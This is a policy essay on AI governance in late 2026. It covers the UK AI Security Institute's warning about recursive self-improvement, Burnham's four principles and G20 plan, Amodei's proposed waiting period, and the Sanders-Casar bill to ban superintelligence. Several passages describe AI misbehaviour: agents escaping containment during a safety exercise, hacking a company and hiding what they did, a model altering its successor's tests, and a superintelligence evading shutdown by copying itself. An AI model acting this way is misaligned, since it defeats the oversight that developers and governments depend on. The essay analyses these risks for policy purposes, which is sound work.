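Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, set out the government's approach at Imperial College London on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He began with the children who worked in the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect them, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes institutions with the expertise to act as well as new laws.

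Narayan compares AISI, which has more than a hundred technical experts, to the mill inspectors of 1833. The comparison is a good argument for paying those experts, but it makes the present arrangement look stronger than it is. The 1833 inspectors had an Act to enforce and could enter a mill without the owner's consent. Britain has not yet passed an equivalent law for AISI, which relies on companies, most of them in California, to provide their models voluntarily.

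Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that the government would not rely on law alone. As evidence that ministers act, he cited the ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a social media ban for under-16s. Both bans protect individuals from particular products, as most AI policy did before 2023, and do not affect how a laboratory trains a frontier model.

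Two weeks after Trump had made the term official in Washington, Narayan also said that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". He did not explain which sense he meant. The American legal definition is broad enough to include film recommenders, so under it the age had already begun and the claim is trivial. In the specialists' sense the claim is very large, and his examples don't support it, because machines can help scientists find medicines or give care workers more time without outperforming the best people at anything. He was probably using the phrase for effect, but he had previously been more careful. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, he had said that many experts take loss of control seriously and that it deserved close attention.

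A few hours after the speech, AISI published its first technical guidance on what international standards might cover. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, writes that the guidance addresses gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models.

### What AISI's directors told the prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July with priorities other than AI. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, that AI was at a "tipping point". He relied on a four-page letter that AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had sent him the day before. The government published it that afternoon as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

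The directors are concerned that companies increasingly use their existing models to build new ones. Because that trend is accelerating, the directors wrote, the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day for a general audience, explains that AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute uses the term recursive self-improvement only for the point at which the whole process needs no human intervention.

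The directors think trouble could start well before that point. According to Inc. Russia's summary of their argument, if models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other models, and mistakes that those models miss can affect the next generation. Suppose a laboratory's agents propose 500 changes to its training software every day and its engineers can read 100. A second model reviews the other 400. One of those introduces a mistake into the program that grades the next model's answers, and the reviewer approves it because the same company trained it on similar data and it misses the same kinds of mistake. The next model then spends weeks learning from wrong grades. Nobody has tried to escape or deceive anyone, but the people running the laboratory no longer know what they are building.

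Secrecy makes this harder for governments to follow. Companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so officials and independent researchers learn late what AI can do. The directors also wrote that signs of recursive self-improvement may become available only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report. This is a reason not to wait for proof, but it also makes the warning hard to test, and a sceptic can fairly ask what evidence would count against it.

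The directors were firmer on safety methods. They wrote that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that these techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. No known method fully ensures that a model acts as its developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary. The directors' argument rests on the lack of evidence that current methods will work, not on a claim that they will fail, so a company could rebut it by producing the evidence.

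Their main conclusion is much more tentative. In the passage The Straits Times quotes, they say they are "highly uncertain" but believe that AI "could advance faster" than people's means of supervising it if development continues as it is now, and they give no probability there. According to Inc. Russia, they think AI-assisted development could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027, but they do not know when or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it, as could the models' inability to interpret ambiguous results. The directors also acknowledged that many of their figures come from the developers' own estimates.

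Researchers outside government had reached a similar view in October. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published by the think tank RAND, found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found that laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research AI does, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. The public evidence therefore supports the need for reporting more strongly than it supports any estimate of how close recursive self-improvement is.

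The directors' remedy is modest compared with their warning. AISI would publish draft standards within weeks on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research and managing risk, and companies would follow them voluntarily. Each developer now decides for itself how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether it keeps to its own limit. A common standard would let outsiders compare companies, but it would not oblige any company to give them access.

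### Burnham's four principles

Burnham went somewhat further than the directors. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the 10 Downing Street press release that followed his evidence, he described the pace of AI as much faster than anyone had expected, although Amodei and others had been predicting rapid progress for years. In the release, the world is "approaching" a dangerous tipping point, whereas he had told MPs it was already there. But he also told them that the picture was not "all doom", and he read out in full what the directors had said about their uncertainty.

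He asked other countries to agree on four principles. The first is control, which means that AI does what people want and people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene. The second is transparency, which means that developers share what they know about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly. The third is independent verification, in which outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks. The fourth is public benefit, so that people can trust AI to serve science and medicine and stay out of criminals' hands.

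A laboratory might finish a model in March and use it privately until September to help design the next one. Under the control principle, its engineers would need a way to notice if the model altered its successor's tests, and to undo the change. Transparency would mean telling the government about the model in March and promptly reporting the altered test. Verification would mean bringing in outside specialists in the spring, when they could still influence the design, instead of a week before launch. The fourth principle would require little of the laboratory at this stage beyond protecting the model from theft. At the moment, the British government would learn only what the laboratory chose to share.

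Burnham's principles have more in common with the White House Accord than the two leaders' speeches suggest. Both call for companies to monitor their models and let outsiders check the controls. But the Accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, whereas Burnham wants governments and the public informed too. Neither specifies what happens when a check fails. Burnham's core rule is that humans "must always retain control over AI systems", but his own advisers have told him that no known method fully guarantees this. A strict reading of the rule would forbid the next generation of models until someone finds such a method, while a looser reading would let any developer that can show reasonable care continue. Burnham has not chosen between them.

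### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 group of the world's largest economies to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact". Britain takes over the group's presidency for 2027, and the leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The G20's main advantage is that both the United States and China are members. But its leaders act by consensus, so any one member can weaken the text, and their statements are political promises that no court will enforce.

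The American government is the obvious difficulty. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", hours before Burnham offered Britain to the same meeting as an "honest broker" on AI. Washington has nevertheless agreed to talk to China about AI and has asked six companies to accept outside auditors. A compact limited to independent checks and incident reports would ask Trump for little beyond what he has already asked of the companies. He would find it much harder to accept a promise to stop when the checks fail.

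More than 20 other countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, have signed a stricter text without waiting for the United States or China. The Finland-led declaration, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", asks for human control and mandatory testing before release. Britain did not sign. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, Burnham was looking for a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI with no further guardrails, and he wanted to reassure Trump about it. Jones thought Britain could sign and then broker terms with the Americans. In the UN speech, Burnham said his G20 plan would bring such initiatives together. He was accepting less strict rules in order to include more countries. That makes sense if the aim is to include the countries that build the models, but only if they eventually agree to something.

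The timetable is also awkward, because the Manchester summit will come at the very end of 2027, the year in which the directors think progress could speed up. Burnham acknowledged that waiting until then would be too late, so the AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, which Trump's government is hosting. Standards can spread without a treaty, because companies, insurers and other governments can adopt them one at a time. The institute already has some partners. According to its own list of announcements, it deepened its work with Australia's institute in May and agreed a joint statement on advanced AI with Germany in June.

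At home, Burnham will chair a new AI Cabinet Committee. He has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government will also pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres. The bill deals with organisations that AI might attack, and would not require frontier laboratories to tell ministers about their next models.

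Most of the next few days' events also concerned cyber-attacks. Burnham had told the MPs that AI tools helped someone attack the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account. The government promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December, and King Charles was due to host a session on AI principles on 4 December. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times, which thought AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham in July, and Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought Burnham's delay reflected poorly on him. Investigators do not yet know who attacked the department. If the attackers were criminals using AI tools, the attack is evidence of misuse but offers little evidence about the loss of control that the directors described. Burnham has used it to make people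 listen to both warnings, which may be good politics but could leave voters thinking that better cyber-security would also protect them from recursive self-improvement.

### What the companies ask for

Employees of AI laboratories had asked for something similar before Burnham did. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. The employees wanted the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In response, IFP suggests that Washington use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants Congress to ensure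 that companies can build data centres in America. Supporters of pacing consider this consistent with their aim, because the country with the most computing power can slow down with less fear of falling behind.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. On 30 November he published a second part with five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei does not think today's models could build their successors without human involvement, but he thinks models may be able to in the near future and calls the practice "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company".

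The speed limit is a waiting period. After a company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, people get time to study it before the company can use it to help build the next one. Amodei compares this to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using such models this way, with an exemption for safety work. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend the period.

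The length of the waiting period matters a great deal. In the extreme case where each model could build its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would allow six and a 90-day wait four, which is slow enough for an outside team to test each model before the next arrives. But a waiting period does not limit how much better each generation is than the last, and the previous model could presumably continue the research during the wait. The exemption for safety work is also hard to police, because a better way to make successors follow instructions makes them both safer and more useful to customers.

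Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for its next frontier model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant to improve security and alignment. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Amodei calls the pretraining delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Outsiders have only his word for the reasons, but he says no incident caused the delay and that he will extend it if the security and alignment work is not good enough by January.

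OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules as well, and has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. It has published a record of its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and has suggested that others could use the record to track and pace progress. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported both steps in *AI #197* in early December.

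The companies and the British government differ mainly over who should write the rules. Amodei is asking Congress, which could bind the most important laboratories but not Chinese ones. Burnham is asking the G20, which includes China but cannot bind anyone. Someone who accepts the whole argument would want both. Neither Congress nor the G20 had agreed to anything by early December.

### Does Britain have any influence?

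Britain is in a weak position to set the world's rules for AI. It builds few frontier models, and its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind in London, belongs to an American company. AISI can test the leading American models only with their makers' permission. The broadcaster Andrew Marr wrote that "control can't come from one country, certainly not this one" (Marr, in *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*). He argued that if politicians stopped the Western laboratories, development would leap ahead in China.

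The dependence has already had practical effects. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell. Jones thinks Britain's special access to American models is part of the reason the government wants to "remain in lock step with the United States", which may help explain why it stayed out of the Finnish declaration. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Because AISI needs companies' permission to inspect their models, it has to think about what it publishes.

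Burnham's defenders can reply that he has never claimed Britain could control AI alone. He wants to use what Britain has. AISI's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives around $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Governments with no testing institute of their own need someone to check whether a developer's safety claims are true, and few bodies outside the companies can do it. The dispute over Anthropic's model did not end cooperation. The AISI directors used data from Anthropic and OpenAI in their letter, and Burnham spoke to Amodei two days before he appeared before the MPs.

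Britain could also stop relying on companies' goodwill. UK officials have told AI companies that they expect full visibility of new models and have threatened legislation if they do not get it. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, wants transparency to be a condition of operating in the country. Such a law would give AISI something closer to the powers of the 1833 inspectors. It would also test whether laboratories value the British market enough to comply rather than withdraw or delay their products. Ministers have avoided that test so far, and until they face it, the objection that Britain cannot compel anyone holds. It is a weaker argument against Britain convening other governments, since no one has suggested another country that is both willing to bring Washington, Beijing and Brussels together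 and better placed to do so.

### Are the companies writing their own rules?

The other common objection is that AI companies will bend regulation in their own favour. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that regulating frontier laboratories, which have "armies of lawyers", lets these incumbents write the rules and keep out competitors. Some on the British left share this suspicion. Hansen, in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, asks whether American technology companies have captured British policy. He points out that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, and that the government then dropped the promise.

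Some awkward facts support the critics. AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. According to the official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, nothing suggests that he took any decision in office in expectation of the job. A parliamentary committee has raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who has taken a global lobbying role. In the same letter, published on the UK Parliament website, the committee asks ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still enough.

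But Hansen's history is evidence against the idea that companies are getting rules for their own benefit. If American companies did influence the British government, they led it to abandon binding rules. The 1,300 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" have different interests from a chief executive, though many probably own shares in their companies. And the directors of AISI and the RAND researchers, who have no model to sell, reached similar conclusions about automated research.

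Audits and risk assessments cost about the same whatever a company's size, so Le Pogam has a point that they weigh most on a small firm that has just reached the frontier. They would not affect his own video company unless it started to train frontier models. Amodei's waiting period would instead burden the leader if Congress copied Anthropic's version, because only a model that advanced the frontier would have to wait. A company three months behind would catch up in the meantime. An incumbent that wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to design the rule that way.

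Le Pogam also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, and this is harder to answer. An agency with the power to extend a 90-day wait could extend it for one company but not its rival, and the president who appoints the agency's head might favour one of them. Congress could limit this risk by publishing the grounds for an extension and letting companies appeal to a court within days. But narrow published grounds might prevent the agency from acting on a danger nobody foresaw when the law was written.

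## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Amodei's waiting period would only slow the building of stronger models, whereas supporters of a prohibition want a point at which it stops. They think nobody should build a superintelligence without first showing that people would keep control of it, and some would not allow it even then. Two members of Congress have turned the argument into a bill with prison terms of up to 20 years.

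### The argument

The case for prohibiting superintelligence starts from the premise that nobody knows how to control one. In the *AI Pause Letter* from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, told AI companies that nobody can "fully understand, predict or control" what they are building. Supporters of a prohibition need only show that nobody has demonstrated control, not that control is impossible. AISI's directors came close to conceding that nobody has demonstrated it in their letter to Burnham.

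The second premise is that nobody could undo a failure. When a bridge collapses, engineers can usually find the weak joint and make the next bridge safer, because people survive the accident and remain in charge of the repairs. A superintelligence would by definition be better than its operators at hacking, planning and persuasion, the skills they would need to regain control of it. If they tried to switch off its data centre, it would probably have foreseen the attempt and copied itself elsewhere. Practising on weaker systems only partly helps, since a method that restrains a model too weak to escape may not restrain one that is strong enough.

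If both premises hold, the developer should have to prove that the system is safe before building it. Governments already require proof of safety for drugs and airliners, but they let the makers build prototypes first. Supporters of a ban think a superintelligence could do damage while it is still a prototype in the laboratory. A government can repeal an unnecessary ban, but it may have no chance to reverse a mistaken decision to allow the system.

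People who favour pacing can accept most of this and still reject a ban, because they expect to learn how to control stronger systems by building slightly stronger ones and studying each. Supporters of a ban doubt that anyone would recognise the last safe step, particularly once AI does much of the research. But they have difficulty describing what would count as proof of control. If the only convincing test requires a working superintelligence, the condition can never be met and a conditional ban becomes permanent. If theory and experiments on weaker systems could be enough, supporters need to explain how, given how little they trust such experiments now.

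### Who wants a ban

The best-known call for a prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published in October 2025. Its signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on which modern AI depends, and people who rarely agree on politics, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders to halt the building of new data centres, quotes the demand. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, the public could refuse a superintelligence even if every expert agreed that it was safe.

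Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants to prevent the development of AGI as well as superintelligence, and to build other kinds of AI instead. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, focuses more on timing in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

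A warning shot is an accident serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. Supporters of a ban think there have already been several. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to help them complete their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) adds three break-ins by Anthropic's models and one by a Meta model, which had internet access because someone had set up a test wrongly. These incidents are good evidence that companies cannot reliably contain their current models, but they are little help in predicting how soon a superintelligence might arrive. People regained control in each case, so the incidents also do not show that a failure would be permanent.

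Some people building the technology also support a ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely result of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, supports a ban without expecting disaster. He thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

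### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Unlike the Statement's signatories, they want the ban to be permanent, though a later Congress could repeal it.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of artificial superintelligence within three weeks. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That describes AGI, and some people would say it describes today's chatbots. By 23 September the definition covered AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's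 *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

The later version is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence but still broader, because the AI doesn't have to outperform humans by a large margin or in nearly every field. It also doesn't specify which humans the AI has to outperform. Suppose a model outperforms a typical adult in 70 of 100 intellectual fields, but the best specialist in only five. It would be an illegal superintelligence if compared with typical adults, but far from one if compared with the best specialists. Today's frontier models may already meet the typical-adult standard, so a court's interpretation could decide whether existing products are legal.

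A second part of the definition covers any AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. Because this part depends on what a system could do rather than its general intelligence, a narrow program that designed unstoppable pathogens might qualify. The ban applies to any "person or entity". The release does not mention the Pentagon, and exempting it would allow the kind of Manhattan Project the US-China commission requested in 2024.

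The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. This may be the most important part of the proposal. The new regulator is supposed to oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, but if the sponsors are right about the danger, a finished one might be able to prevent that, so the law would have to work earlier. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, a report on the progressive news site Common Dreams. He would stop AI from developing new AI "instead of humans", whereas Amodei would only delay that process.

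The list is badly uneven, however. The ability to help design a nerve agent is a clear danger that experts can test for. The ability to deceive is much more common, since a chatbot that can write a convincing villain for a novel can also write a convincing lie. Unless the department defined deception more narrowly, a strict regulator could ban almost every general-purpose model for being able to deceive.

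Development of advanced AI would stop immediately and not resume until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written its rules, which could take years. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the law that created it, but Congress assembled it largely from existing agencies. An AI department would need to hire scientists whom the laboratories pay very well, and federal rules often take more than a year to write even without lawsuits.

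After the pause, a company would submit a plan before developing an advanced model and obtain approval before releasing it publicly. The department would monitor models throughout their life cycle and oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands. The government would know about a model before its training began, which would reduce the secrecy that worried AISI's directors.

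People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution and the loss of their charter, according to MeriTalk, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to stop anyone else from building it.

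### What a compute threshold would catch

A pause on "advanced" AI needs a rule for which systems count. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) applies the pause to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This figure calls for some caution because the sponsors' own summaries don't include it. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such chips would need about 12 days at full speed, or perhaps a month at the efficiency large clusters usually achieve.

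Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about twice the threshold of 10²⁵. The estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, or about 50 times the threshold. Both figures are uncertain because the companies do not publish full accounts, but an error of 20 or 30% would not put either model below the threshold.

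A pause at that level would therefore cover much more than the most advanced models. It would stop American companies from training a successor to ChatGPT, or a new model on the scale of one that is more than three years old. Hospitals' image-reading software, loan-scoring programs and most start-ups' products would stay far below that level, which fits Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI. The sponsors describe a pause on development, so existing chatbots would probably keep running, though a company that kept updating them would increasingly need to know whether an update counted as development.

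Another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), sponsored by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, sets a threshold ten times higher, covering systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 would be at five times that threshold, and GPT-4 at a fifth of it.

Legislators like these computing thresholds because a company has to plan its computing before it trains a model, and thousands of chips are hard to hide. A model's abilities can't be tested until there is a model to test. The EU uses a compute threshold in its AI Act for similar reasons. But computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, mainly because developers keep finding ways to get more from it. Some researchers have estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to roughly a third every year. At that pace, in three years a developer could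 use 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ today, about half of Grok 4's total, and the model would escape the pause.

Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability without as much computing. They can give a finished model better tools or more time to think about each problem, and neither adds to the total computing used in training. That total also doesn't measure what a model learned. A small model trained on viral genomes might be more dangerous than a huge one trained to predict the weather.

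A threshold makes more sense for choosing which models to inspect than for deciding which are dangerous, and only if someone keeps updating it. The 2025 bill lets the energy secretary propose a new definition, subject to approval by Congress, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills.

### Three objections

Critics doubt that a criminal ban on superintelligence could make clear what it forbids. Landes writes that the term needs a definition that would survive constitutional scrutiny. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for an ordinary person to follow, and an engineer facing 20 years in prison might not be able to tell when a model begins to exceed people "across most domains".

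Supporters can reply that governments regulate many things without a perfect definition. Officials certify aircraft by weighing evidence, for example, because there is no formula for safety. This argument supports licensing, but not prison terms that depend on the same judgement. Congress could attach criminal penalties only to acts that are easy to identify, such as training a model above a stated size without approval or hiding a training run, and leave the department to decide whether a particular system comes too close to superintelligence. The ban would then rely heavily on officials' judgement, which brings back Le Pogam's worry about who controls the kill switch.

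Opponents also say that a ban would push the work abroad. Landes warns that a pause without a matching international agreement could help adversaries gain on the United States without reducing the danger. The most familiar version of this objection concerns China, but companies and researchers could also move to friendly countries with weaker rules. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs the AI safety start-up Neolithic, replied in Common Dreams that "existential risk affects us all" and that China is worried too. His reply supports seeking an agreement, which the bill would require the government to do, but it does not address what the United States should do if that attempt fails. Casar's comparison with other industries, none of which sets its own risk tolerance, does not address this either.

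Export controls would help somewhat, because a laboratory that moved abroad would still need advanced chips, and American companies design most of them. But existing controls have gaps. One loophole let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the Commerce Department did not issue a rule addressing it until 16 November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

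The third objection is that a ban would sacrifice cures for diseases and other scientific advances. Casar has said he is excited about medical breakthroughs, and Aguirre's proposal to build other kinds of AI would keep some of them. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley who wants an immediate halt to training new frontier models, thinks society should adapt to the "revolutionary tech we already have", according to Common Dreams. These responses only partly answer the objection. A hospital could keep its current software, but Fithian's halt would stop work on the general-purpose models that many scientists now use, and a ban would rule out any discoveries that only a superintelligence could make.

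A rough calculation shows how strongly the length of a worthwhile delay depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Assume, very generously, that a superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived. Assume also that building it now carries a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the lower end of Hinton's estimate of the danger from AI. The expected loss is 800 million lives, or about 13 years of ordinary deaths, so a delay of up to about 13 years would be worthwhile if it removed the risk. With a 1% chance, the expected loss is 80 million lives and the longest worthwhile delay is about 16 months.

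Counting future generations, or expecting superintelligence to produce fewer cures, would justify a much longer delay. But the delay would not reduce the risk unless researchers used it to learn how to control superintelligence. A long ban justified by these assumptions therefore needs a serious research programme, while the sponsors' summaries concentrate on monitoring and enforcement.

Some people who share the bill's aims are not convinced by it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

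### After the midterms

The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress where Sanders and Casar introduced it. On 3 November Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Sanders called on the new majority to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, made the same two demands and asked for federal regulation. She argued that the matter "can't wait until 2027", but Republicans control Congress until the new members take office in January. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January.

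The election gave Democrats a reason to act on AI, but it is less clear that voters want a ban on superintelligence. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Landes reports that around 33 restrictions passed in local votes on about 45 data-centre measures, and that the main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. People who voted for these restrictions may have no view on superintelligence.

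Congress has also not settled who would handle the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not given his position. If Democrats follow their custom of promoting the senior member, Frank Pallone would chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee and Maria Cantwell the Senate Commerce Committee, which deal with much of technology law. Neither had sponsored the ban when Sanders and Casar unveiled it.

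A ban on superintelligence is very unlikely to become law before Trump leaves office in January 2029. Even with every Democrat in favour, the sponsors would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump told the UN in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He was renaming AI in the same speech and may have meant the whole technology, but either way he would probably veto a ban. In his first term, Congress overrode one of his ten vetoes, on the annual defence bill.

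Narrower measures have better prospects. A new cross-party House caucus on AI safety already has more than two dozen members. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Trahan's version would let companies continue the automated research that Casar wants to stop, but the government would learn how far they had got.

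## The case that the framing misleads governments

Critics of the superintelligence framing think it is a mistake for governments to plan for a machine that nobody has built, whether the plan is a race, a treaty or a ban. Some argue that AI changes a society only as fast as its institutions adopt it, so a sudden leap is the wrong thing to prepare for. Others say that talk of superintelligence serves the companies that sell AI, or that it draws attention away from harms already happening at work, in policing and in public services. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

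The critics agree that stories about AI affect what governments do. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev study how three rival camps shape regulation: people who fear a catastrophe, people who want to unleash the technology, and scholars critical of AI. *AI as Social Technology* says that predictions about AGI have become a genre "more liable to confuse smart people and lead them astray" than to guide public action.

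### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed version of the argument about institutions in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, which they think both people who are hopeful about AI and people who fear it tend to do.

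Their argument depends on the delay between a model gaining a capability and that capability having wider effects. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separates invention (the large language model), innovation (a product such as an AI code editor) and diffusion, in which individuals try the product and then adapt to it. If a model could read chest X-rays as well as a radiologist, a hospital would still have to buy a product built on it, connect it to patients' records, satisfy a regulator and decide who is responsible for a missed tumour. In an interview that the Carnegie Endowment summarises, Kapoor points to the continuing demand for radiologists and adds that even very capable systems gain power only through choices that people and institutions make.

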